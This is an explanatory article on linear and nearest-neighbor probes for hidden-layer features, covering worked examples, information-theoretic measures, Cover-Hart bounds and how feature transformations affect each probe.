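# Nearest-neighbor and linear probes for reading the content of hidden layers

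## What are the two kinds of probe and how do they work?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers use to test whether some property of an input can be read from a layer of a trained neural network. They feed the network inputs without changing it, record the numbers the layer produces, and check whether the classifier can predict the property from those numbers alone. Two kinds of probe are common. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers. A nearest-neighbor probe, or kNN probe, stores labelled examples and predicts from the labels of those closest to the new input.

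Suppose someone wants to know whether layer 6 of an image network distinguishes cats from dogs. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before it. For one photograph, layer 6 might produce 512 numbers. This list is the layer's *representation* of the photograph, a vector that can also be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. None of the numbers has a known meaning, so a more promising approach than inspecting them is to collect a few thousand photographs that people have labeled "cat" or "dog", run them all through the network, and look for a rule that predicts the labels from the vectors.

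The network's weights must stay fixed while the rule is being fitted, and the vectors the network produces with its weights fixed are called *frozen features*. If fitting the rule could also change the weights, the network might learn to tell cats from dogs during the measurement, and the score would then apply to the changed network rather than the original.

The rule also has to work on photographs that weren't used to find it, so the researcher fits it on a training set and scores it on a separate test set. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018), a guide for neuroscientists, gives the example of a decoder, the neuroscientist's word for a probe, fitted to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It will succeed on new recordings of those two pictures almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because different pictures produce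 different responses everywhere. Adding more pictures does not help if the test reuses them, since a decoder with one weight per measured channel can overfit to a larger set too. Only a test on different cats and dogs gives evidence about whether the region encodes the category. The same precaution applies to artificial networks, perhaps even more so, because they usually have no measurement noise, and a photograph in both sets gives exactly the same vector twice.

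*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language processing, writes the network as *f* and its output at layer *l* as *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. The probe is a second function, *g*, that maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to the property of interest. The score depends on *g* and the labelled examples as well as on *f*, so an accuracy of 88% at telling cats from dogs is never a measure of layer 6 alone.

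### The linear probe

Write *h* for the frozen feature vector of one photograph. The linear probe has a matrix *W*, with one row of weights per class, and a vector *b*, with one number per class. Multiplying each row by *h*, adding up, and adding the class's entry of *b* gives one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

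At the start *W* and *b* are arbitrary and the probabilities are worthless. Fitting means adjusting them to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the right animal costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The quantity to minimize is the average over the *N* training photographs, usually with a penalty on large weights:

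$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The penalty is the regularization, and λ sets its strength. It discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. It also ensures that a best *W* exists. Without the penalty, if some flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the probe can always lower its loss by scaling *W* up. After fitting the probe, the researcher applies *W* and *b* to each test photograph, takes the class with the highest probability, and reports the fraction of photographs classified correctly.

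Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this recipe and the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked each probe's training signal from passing back into the model so that measuring would not change it. They preferred linear probes to more elaborate ones because a linear probe's loss is convex. The fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the result depends on the features rather than on the luck of the optimizer.

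Their experiment used linear probes to predict object categories from ResNet-50, an image network with 16 main blocks. The labels were the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On held-out images, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell with nearly every block, to 79% after the sixth and 31% after the sixteenth, so the categories became easier to read with a weighted sum deeper in this network.

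The sixth block outputs a 28 × 28 grid with 512 numbers at each position, about 400,000 in all, so a linear probe for 1,000 classes would need 400 million weights. Alain and Bengio compromised, as most users of probes still must, by pooling over the grid and keeping only 512 numbers. They did this partly to save space, but they also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its results meaningless.

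Neuroscientists had been fitting linear decoders for more than a decade by then. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to brain-imaging work of the early 2000s, including *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005). In that study, subjects looked at striped patterns in one of eight orientations while a scanner recorded activity in 3-millimeter cubes of their visual cortex. For each orientation, the researchers fitted a weighted sum over 400 cubes, and the decoder's output was the orientation with the largest sum. On trials not used for fitting, the typical error was between 18 and 31 degrees depending on the subject, compared with about 53 for guessing. Single cubes carried hardly any usable signal, but the weighted sum combined many weak preferences into a strong one. This decoder is a linear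 probe with a different fitting procedure, a support vector machine, which also finds a flat boundary.

Neuroscientists now use almost exactly the version above. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a study of object recognition in monkeys, fits logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty to the firing rates of neurons. It first rescales each neuron's rate using only the training data, so that the test images don't influence the fit.

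### The nearest-neighbor probe

The nearest-neighbor probe needs no fitting. The researcher runs the labelled training photographs through the network once and stores their feature vectors and labels as the *reference set*. To classify a new photograph, the probe computes its vector *h*, measures how close *h* is to every stored vector *r*, picks the *k* closest, and takes a vote among their labels.

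Two measures of closeness are in common use. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as seen from the origin:

$$d(h, r) = \sqrt{\sum_m (h_m - r_m)^2}, \qquad s(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. It ignores length, so the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have a similarity of 1. For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance *d* and cosine similarity *s* always rank neighbors in the same order, because *d*² = 2 − 2*s*. Work on image models mostly uses cosine similarity. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* used Euclidean distance between patterns of neural firing, with *k* = 1, and ran a linear decoder on the same neurons for comparison. The two methods gave similar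 results, though the linear decoder was typically more accurate.

In the simplest vote each neighbor counts once. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, gave closer neighbors more say. Each class *c* collects the total

$$V_c = \sum_{i \in N_k} \exp(s_i/\tau)\, \mathbf{1}[c_i = c]$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* nearest neighbors, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine similarity of neighbor *i*, and the last factor is 1 if that neighbor belongs to class *c* and 0 otherwise. The class with the largest total wins. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how fast a neighbor's influence fades. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.07, at which a neighbor whose similarity is lower by 0.1 counts for only about a quarter as much. That steepness is why they could afford to let 200 neighbors vote.

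Nearest-neighbor probes work at hidden layers as well as at the end of a network. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) put probes with *k* = 30 after successive layers of image classifiers, from the raw input to the final output. For every image, they recorded the point from which all later probes agreed with the network's final answer. This happened earlier for clear, typical images than for confusing or mislabelled ones. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) also search for neighbors in every hidden layer, but they use the result as a deployed classifier with its own confidence estimates rather than as a measurement of the network.

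### Six points by hand

Real features have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose layer 6 produces two numbers per photograph, and the training set has three cats, at (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (1, 0), and three dogs, at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). The cats are mostly on the left and the dogs mostly on the right, with one exception each. The query, a new photograph, is at (−1, 0.1), right beside the dog at (−1, 0).

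We first fit the linear probe without a penalty. The points are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so the second number gets a weight of zero. Swapping left and right swaps the cats and the dogs, so *b* is also zero. The only unknown left is *a*, the dog row's weight on the first number minus the cat row's. If we write *t* for exp(*a*) and set the slope of the loss to zero, we get *t*³ − 3*t* − 4 = 0, so *t* is about 2.20 and *a* about 0.79. One way to write the result is a row of (−0.39, 0) for cat and (0.39, 0) for dog. At the query, the cat score is 0.39 and the dog score is −0.39. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.69 for cat, so the probe predicts *cat*. A penalty would shrink the weights and move this probability toward 0.5, but the boundary would stay on the vertical axis.

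The nearest-neighbor probe needs the closeness of the query to each stored point:

| Stored point | Label | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Weight at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | dog | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1,490,000 |
| (−2, 1) | cat | 1.35 | 0.934 | 628,000 |
| (−2, −1) | cat | 1.49 | 0.845 | 176,000 |
| (1, 0) | cat | 2.00 | −0.995 | no vote |
| (2, 1) | dog | 3.13 | −0.845 | no vote |
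| (2, −1) | dog | 3.20 | −0.934 | no vote |

With *k* = 3, both measures give the same three neighbors. Two are cats and one is a dog, so a plain majority vote predicts *cat*, as the linear probe does. The weighted vote gives the dog 1,490,000 and the two cats 804,000 combined, so it predicts *dog*. The prediction is also *dog* with *k* = 1, but with *k* = 3 and τ raised to 0.2, the weighted vote predicts *cat* again. Whether *dog* is the better answer depends on whether that one dog is a fluke or the edge of a real cluster of dogs, and six points are too few to tell.

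The example also shows why accuracy on the training points is a poor guide. The linear probe gets two of the six points wrong, the strays. A nearest-neighbor probe with *k* = 1 gets all six right, but only because every stored point is its own nearest neighbor, and it would do so even if the labels were random.

### Fitted weights against stored examples

A linear probe scores each class by comparing the query with one fitted vector *w<sub>c</sub>*, which acts as a prototype for the whole class. Wu and colleagues replaced such vectors with the stored features of actual images when training and evaluating their network, and pointed out that weight vectors are valid only for the classes that produced them. The same is true of a linear probe's vectors, so a researcher who wants to test layer 6 for foxes as well has to fit the probe again. With a nearest-neighbor probe, the researcher only has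 to add some labelled foxes to the reference set.

The linear probe has more settings. Researchers have to choose the strength of the penalty, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the number of passes over the training data. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a fairly typical recipe of 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.005 with no penalty. These choices can affect accuracy because researchers stop after a fixed number of passes. With a convex loss, most of them should not matter if training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) saw accuracy vary a good deal with the learning rate, and gave this as their reason for also reporting nearest-neighbor scores.

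The nearest-neighbor probe requires choosing *k*, a distance measure, and, if the vote uses weights, τ. Caron and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best in most of their runs, while *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses 10. Baldock and colleagues report that their accuracies hardly changed over a wide range of *k*. The choice of distance measure deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Each dimension affects the distance according to the scale the network gave it, and the nearest-neighbor probe, unlike the linear probe, cannot learn to ignore a useless dimension.

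Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, call nearest-neighbor classifiers fast and light. This is true of the setup, which needs only one pass of the data through the network. A linear probe needs many passes over the features, but the researcher can often compute them once and save them. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second with ResNet-50, but could read saved features for 6,000 images a second from disk. For 100 passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, saving the features cuts the time from two weeks to about nine hours. This doesn't work if the researcher randomly crops and flips the images during fitting, as Caron and colleagues did, because every pass then needs new features.

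At test time, however, a nearest-neighbor probe needs more computation and memory than a linear one. For ImageNet, a linear probe compares each query with 1,000 weight vectors, while a nearest-neighbor probe compares it with 1.2 million stored vectors, all kept in memory. Wu and colleagues needed only 600 megabytes for a million images, but they had compressed each image to 128 numbers, and features of 2,048 numbers would take 16 times as much. The search is still manageable for a single test of 50,000 images, since it takes about 60 billion comparisons, against 120 billion for 100 passes of linear fitting. It becomes a burden when somebody wants quick answers at many layers. The interactive tool described in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses nearest-neighbor probes at hidden layers and speeds them up with approximate search and principal component analysis,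 which keeps only the directions in which the features vary most. Both shortcuts can alter the reading a little, because approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbor and the label may depend on a direction that was discarded.

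## What does it mean for a layer to contain information?

The error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes on ResNet-50 fell at almost every block from the input to the output because information about the object in the photograph became easier to extract with a weighted sum. The later blocks cannot contain more of this information, in the standard technical sense, because each block works only from what the previous block passes on. Nearest-neighbor probes measure neither the amount of information nor how easily a weighted sum can extract it.

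### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Write *X* for the input, *Y* for its label, and *Z* for the feature vector that some layer computes from *X*. The uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the features is its entropy, *H(Y)*. The mutual information between label and features is the part of this uncertainty that the features remove:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

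Here *H(Y | Z)* is the average uncertainty left for someone who sees the features and reasons perfectly from them. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, *H(Y)* is 1 bit. If the more likely animal given the features always has a probability of 0.9, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The data-processing inequality states that for any function *f*,

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

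Anyone who has *X* can compute *f(X)*, so *X* contains at least as much information about the label as *f(X)* does. Information about the label therefore can't increase from one layer to the next. The raw pixels contain at least as much information about the object category as the last block of ResNet-50 does, even though the linear probe could read almost none of it from the pixels.

In language models, the information may not decrease at all. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) considers BERT, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, some function can recover the sentence from its vectors. Applying the data-processing inequality to BERT and then to this inverse function shows that the vectors and the sentence contain exactly the same information about any grammatical label.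 On this view, we would learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe, because it would only measure a property of language.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors were all different. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and include most chatbots. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors at the last position is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector, and the proof shows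 that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the zero-volume set. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

So the last vector contains, in Shannon's sense, every fact that follows from the prompt, even whether its number of words is prime. But extracting those facts can be difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct the exact text if they have the vectors at every position of a layer. Their algorithm tries one word piece after another until one reproduces the first vector, then moves on to the second. They leave doing this efficiently from the last vector alone as an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the input text as uniquely determined but difficult to compute.

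The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and rounding can create collisions. Image networks often pool over positions or set negative numbers to zero, which can permanently destroy information, but the inequality still applies to these networks.

Even with powerful probes, mutual information is hard to measure. A probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than *H(Y | Z)*, except by luck on a finite test set, so subtracting it from *H(Y)* gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, though other researchers dispute this advice. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer networks and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They assumed that BERT's vectors determine the word, which means they can't contain less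 information than fastText's. Yet in Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 bits with fastText. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, because the richer vectors were harder to learn from with a finite training set. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of "ease of extraction", but didn't attempt one.

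### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring information relative to the reader. It starts with the example of an intercepted enemy message, encrypted with a public key that everybody knows. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does. But the encrypted message is nearly worthless to any real reader, whose computing power is limited.

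The reader is a family of predictors, *V*. Each predictor *f* in the family takes the features *z* and returns a probability for every label. It can also receive no features at all, which we write as ∅. The usable information, or V-information, is the drop in the best achievable cross-entropy when the family gets to see the features:

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = \underbrace{\inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right]}_{H_V(Y)} \; - \; \underbrace{\inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[Z](Y)\right]}_{H_V(Y \mid Z)}$$

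The symbol "inf" means the lowest value that any member of the family can reach or approach. The family must always be able to ignore the features, which guarantees that the result is never negative.

For a linear probe, *V* is the set of all functions softmax(*Wz* + *b*). When *W* is zero, the probe ignores the features and *b* can match the class frequencies, so *H<sub>V</sub>(Y)* is the ordinary entropy of the labels. The other term is the lowest cross-entropy that any *W* and *b* can achieve, and fitting the probe searches for this minimum. To estimate the linearly usable information, a researcher fits the probe and subtracts its cross-entropy on the test set from the entropy of the labels.

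If the six cats and dogs from the hand-worked example were the whole population, each position would belong to exactly one animal, so the two numbers from layer 6 would hold the full 1 bit about the label. The fitted linear probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.83 for four of the points and 0.31 for the two strays. Its average cross-entropy is 0.74 bits, so a linear probe can use only 0.26 bits of the 1 bit present.

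On real data the estimate tends to be somewhat too low, since weights fitted to a finite sample are never better than the best weights in the family. A strong penalty or early stopping lowers it further. Accuracy, which most papers report, is a cruder measure of the same thing because it counts only whether the highest-scoring label is correct. Two layers with 88% accuracy can therefore differ in how much uncertainty they remove.

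When *V* is the set of all possible predictors, V-information equals mutual information. When *V* is linear regression with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it becomes *R*², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the target. V-information also depends on direction, because computing *Y* from *Z* may be easy even when computing *Z* from *Y* is infeasible.

Most importantly for probing, usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message creates usable information for someone who can read only plain text, and the blocks of ResNet-50 do the same for a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes the reverse case, in which a layer encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form and has high total information but low usable information. A layer can therefore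 score poorly on a linear probe without having lost any information about the label. A good score shows that a linear probe can extract the label, but not that the network uses it.

Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from *N* examples typically shrinks as 1/√*N*, so quadrupling the data halves the error. For linear regression with bounded weights and features of bounded length, their guarantee does not depend on the number of dimensions.

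### What nearest neighbors estimate

A nearest-neighbor probe fits this definition less well. It has no fixed family of predictors, so its boundary can become more complicated with each example added to the reference set. Let η(*z*) be the probability that a photograph with features *z* shows a dog. The probe estimates η locally, at the query, as the share of dogs among the query's *k* nearest neighbors.

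Someone who knew η exactly would name the likelier animal and be wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). Averaging this probability over all photographs gives the Bayes error, *R\**, the lowest error any classifier could reach from these features. It is zero only if the features determine the label of every photograph.

With enough data, even a single neighbor gets surprisingly close to this. Suppose the reference set is so large that the nearest neighbor is practically on top of the query. Both photographs then have the same probability η of showing a dog, and their labels are independent draws. The probe is wrong when the labels differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). If *m* stands for the smaller of η and 1 − η, this equals 2*m*(1 − *m*). The average of *m* is *R\**, and the average of *m*² is at least *R\**², so the error *R* of the one-neighbor probe in the limit of infinite data satisfies

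$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published this bound for two classes in 1967. They assumed, among other conditions, that η is continuous except at exceptional points. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave two short proofs, one due to Charles Stone, that the bound holds for every distribution of points and labels.

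If the Bayes error is 0.10, the neighbor error in the limit is at most 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. In the other direction, a limiting neighbor error of 0.18 implies a Bayes error of at least

$$R^* \ge \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R}}{2} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{0.64}}{2} = 0.10$$

and at most 0.18. Where the Bayes error falls in that range depends on how the uncertainty is spread. If every photograph has a 10% chance of carrying the unexpected label, a Bayes error of 0.10 gives a neighbor error of exactly 0.18. If instead a fifth of the photographs are pure coin flips and the rest are certain, the Bayes error is again 0.10, but so is the neighbor error, because no method does better or worse than half on a coin flip.

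Using more neighbors brings the error closer to the Bayes error. If every photograph has a 10% chance of the unexpected label, the limiting error falls from 0.18 with one neighbor to 0.122 with three, and with 21 it is within about a millionth of 0.10. Photographs with η close to one half need far more neighbors, so no fixed *k* is enough for every distribution. Stone proved in 1977 that the error converges to the Bayes error for any distribution in a finite-dimensional space if *k* grows without limit while *k*/*n* shrinks to zero, where *n* is the size of the reference set. The growing *k* averages out the randomness of the labels, while the shrinking *k*/*n* keeps the neighbors close to the query. Taking *k* = √*n* satisfies both conditions, and for ImageNet it would mean about 1,100 neighbors. In *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*,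 Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994) showed that if *k* also grows faster than log *n*, the averaged neighbor labels converge for practically every sequence of samples, not just on average over samples.

### Why the limit is far away

All of this assumes neighbors that are practically on top of the query. In a space with many dimensions they aren't.

Suppose that η is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most some constant *L* per unit of distance. The neighbors' share of dogs then misses the true η for two reasons. There are only *k* labels in the vote, which contributes random error of about 1/√*k*. The neighbors also lie some distance away, where η is a little different. With *n* points spread over *d* dimensions, the distance to the *k*-th neighbor grows as (*k*/*n*)<sup>1/*d*</sup>. Squaring and adding gives a bound on the mean squared error of the form

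$$\frac{1}{k} + c\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d}$$

where *c* depends on *L*. Now try to halve the root-mean-square error. The random part requires four times as many neighbors. The distance has to halve as well, which requires 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many points per neighbor. Together that is 2<sup>*d*+2</sup> times the data. Put differently, the best choice of *k* grows as *n*<sup>2/(*d*+2)</sup>, and the error falls as *n*<sup>−1/(*d*+2)</sup>.

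Halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten. For ImageNet, 4,096 times the data would be almost 5 billion labelled images. The relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. It can be much smaller than the length of the vector, but an intrinsic dimension of ten is still not high for a hidden layer.

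This rate is pessimistic for classification because it describes the error in estimating η, while a correct classification only requires the vote to fall on the correct side of one half. If the network has separated the classes so that nearly every neighborhood contains a single class, a rough estimate is enough, and the classification error falls much faster. This is presumably why neighbor probes work on trained networks at all.

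As data accumulate, the linear probe's error quickly levels off at the lowest error a linear classifier can achieve, even if the Bayes error is far lower. The neighbor probe's error keeps moving toward the Bayes error but may never get close to it. The neighbor probe's score on a finite reference set depends on the geometry of the layer as well as the information in it, so an observed error of 18% does not by itself rule out a Bayes error of zero.

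### How a feature transformation changes the neighbor error

Classical results on nearest neighbors concern distances between raw inputs, while a probe measures distances between features. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, extended the theory to the second case for two classes. Let *f* be the network up to the chosen layer, with *d*-dimensional output. Let *g* be any function that turns the features back into a probability, and let *L<sub>g</sub>* be the steepest rate at which *g* changes. Finally, let ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>(*f*) be the mean squared difference between *g*(*f*(*x*)) and the true probability given the raw input, η(*x*). The expected neighbor error exceeds the Bayes error of the raw input by at most

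$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right) + O\!\left(L_g \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt[4]{\ell_g(f)}\right)$$

where *O* hides constant factors. The terms in *k* and *n* are the vote's randomness and the distance to the neighbors, as before, except that *d* and the steepness now belong to the features instead of the pixels. The term in ℓ<sub>*g*</sub> does not shrink with more data. It covers what the transformation has lost, or what *g* fails to recover.

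Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation safe if it leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Any transformation that keeps all inputs distinct is safe. Taking the absolute value is unsafe if one class lies at negative values and the other at the matching positive ones. A transformation can also be safe while discarding nearly all of the input. For example, a function that maps an image to its most likely label leaves the Bayes error unchanged. With unlimited data, searching for neighbors among the raw inputs would be best, since a transformation can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. With limited data, the gain from a smoother, lower-dimensional space usually far outweighs any increase in Bayes error.

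The theorem also connects the two probes. If *g* is a logistic regression with weights *w*, its steepness is at most ‖*w*‖/4, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose two layers support equally good logistic regressions, one with ‖*w*‖ = 1 and the other with ‖*w*‖ = 10. Moving straight across the boundary, the probability of "dog" climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 over a distance of 4 in one layer and 0.4 in the other. A neighbor half a unit away is probably a good guide in the layer with small weights, and may well be on the wrong side of the boundary in the layer with large ones. The linear probe's accuracy doesn't register the difference. (The comparison makes sense only on a common scale, because doubling all the features halves the weights. Rimanic and colleagues rescaled the features to lie between −1 and 1 before fitting.)

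They tested these ideas on three image datasets and three text datasets with 30 feature transformations, from principal component analysis (PCA) to pretrained networks. The image datasets include MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, each with ten classes. The lowest neighbor errors they found on these two datasets for any *k* between 1 and 250 include the following.

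| Features | Numbers per image | Error on MNIST | Error on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 (MNIST), 3,072 (CIFAR10) | 2.9% | 64.6% |
| PCA | 32 | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| ResNet50-V2 | 2,048 | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 2,048 | 80.4% | 9.2% |

On CIFAR10 the error drops from 64.6% to 9.2%, although no network can add information to the pixels. Vector length explains little, since all three networks produce 2,048 numbers. EfficientNet-B5 has the lowest error in the table on the photographs and the highest on the digits, so whether a layer's geometry is good depends on the inputs and labels.

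Across the image datasets, the squared error of a logistic regression on the features was closely correlated with the one-neighbor error, and adding the size of the weights improved the match only slightly. On Yelp reviews, a text dataset with five classes, however, several feature sets gave similar logistic-regression accuracy but noticeably different one-neighbor accuracy. Adding the size of the weights improved the match considerably there, because among feature sets with similar squared error, those with smaller weights tended to have lower neighbor error. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, squared error and weight size together had a correlation of 0.917 with the one-neighbor error, and up to 0.97 with the error at *k* = 8.

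These are correlations over a few dozen feature sets, and the theorem gives only an upper bound with unknown constants, so it can't predict the neighbor error of a particular layer. But the theorem gives a reason why two layers with the same linear score can have different neighbor scores.

### Estimating the best accuracy a dataset allows

The same group turned the Cover–Hart bound into a practical tool. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, describe Snoopy, a system for people who want to know whether a target accuracy is realistic before they pay for training. If many labels are wrong, no model may be able to reach the target. Snoopy measures the one-neighbor error *R<sub>n</sub>* on a set of features and converts it into an estimate of the Bayes error, using the version of the bound for *C* classes:

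$$\hat{R} = \frac{R_n}{1 + \sqrt{1 - \frac{C}{C-1}R_n}}$$

For two classes and an error of 0.18, this gives 0.18/1.8 = 0.10 again.

An estimate from a single set of features can be badly misleading. Features from EfficientNet-B5 would give an estimate of at least 61% for the Bayes error on MNIST, although nearest neighbors among the raw pixels are wrong only 2.9% of the time. Snoopy therefore computes the estimate for many feature sets and takes the lowest. This is reasonable because a transformation cannot lower the Bayes error, and a finite reference set raises the neighbor error on average, so both tend to make the estimate too high. However, the formula that converts neighbor error to Bayes error assumes the worst case of the bound, which can make the estimate too low. For two classes, the formula at most halves the neighbor error, so apart from sampling noise the estimate cannot fall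 below half the true Bayes error.

Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy by adding a known amount of label noise. Replacing a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones raises the Bayes error by ρ(1 − 1/*C* − *R\**). With ten classes and no initial error, replacing 40% of the labels raises it to 36%. They compared Snoopy's estimates with the best published error plus this increase, and also tested it on versions of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with real labeling mistakes. Its estimates were mostly as good as or better than those from logistic regression and automated model search, though logistic regression did slightly better on two of the text datasets.

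Snoopy's main advantage is speed. On CIFAR100, it took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with almost 10 hours to fine-tune one network with a single choice of settings. Correcting labels doesn't move any points, so their nearest neighbors stay the same, and Snoopy can update its estimate for 10,000 test images in 0.2 milliseconds after a round of corrections.

An answer of "unrealistic" needs more caution than "realistic", because unsuitable features or too few examples can also produce it. Snoopy also fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of *n*, to predict how many more examples are needed to reach a target. On CIFAR100 with 40% noise, it predicted that fewer than 10,000 more images would lower the estimated error to 50%, which is plausible. But the fitted error approaches zero as *n* grows, whatever the noise, so every target looks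 reachable with enough data. When the target error equaled the noise level, Snoopy predicted a need for more than 16 million extra images in one case and 84 million in another. Renggli and colleagues advise treating such numbers as a sign that the target is out of reach.

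## Which arrangements of points does each probe read well?

Two layers can have the same linear score but very different neighbor scores. If a layer has 512 numbers per photograph and we multiply only the first by 1,000, a linear probe can compensate by dividing its weights on that number by 1,000. A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights to adjust, so the first number now determines almost all of the distance between photographs.

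### Changes that make no difference

Suppose we replace every feature vector *h* with *Ah* + *c*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a fixed shift. If a linear probe used *W* and *b* on the old features, a probe with weights *WA*<sup>−1</sup> and offset *b* − *WA*<sup>−1</sup>*c* gives the same scores on the new ones:

$$WA^{-1}(Ah + c) + b - WA^{-1}c = Wh + b$$

The same argument works in reverse, so both sets of features allow the same linear classifiers and have the same lowest loss. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, conclude that two pretrained networks whose features differ by an invertible linear map have the same linear probing loss on every task. Their statement allows for a penalty on the weights, but the proof works only without one, because *WA*<sup>−1</sup> and *W* usually differ in size.

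For Euclidean neighbors the shift cancels, since the difference between two points becomes *A*(*h* − *r*). If *A* rotates, reflects, or multiplies everything by the same number, the order of the distances stays the same. Any other invertible *A* stretches some direction *u* more than some direction *v*. If the query is at the origin, one stored point is just under 1 away along *u*, and another is 1 away along *v*, then the first is closer before the change but not after it.

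Cosine similarity also does not change under rotation, reflection or uniform scaling, or even when each vector is scaled by a different amount. But a shift can change it. For example, subtracting 1.5 from every coordinate of (1, 1) and (2, 2) lowers their similarity from 1 to −1. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves similar facts about the overlap between the cosine neighbors of two models.

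| Change to the features | Linear probe without penalty | Euclidean neighbors | Cosine neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same |
| Uniform scaling | same | same | same |
| Shift | same | same | can change |
| Stretching some directions more than others | same | can change | can change |
| Rescaling each vector separately | can change | can change | same |

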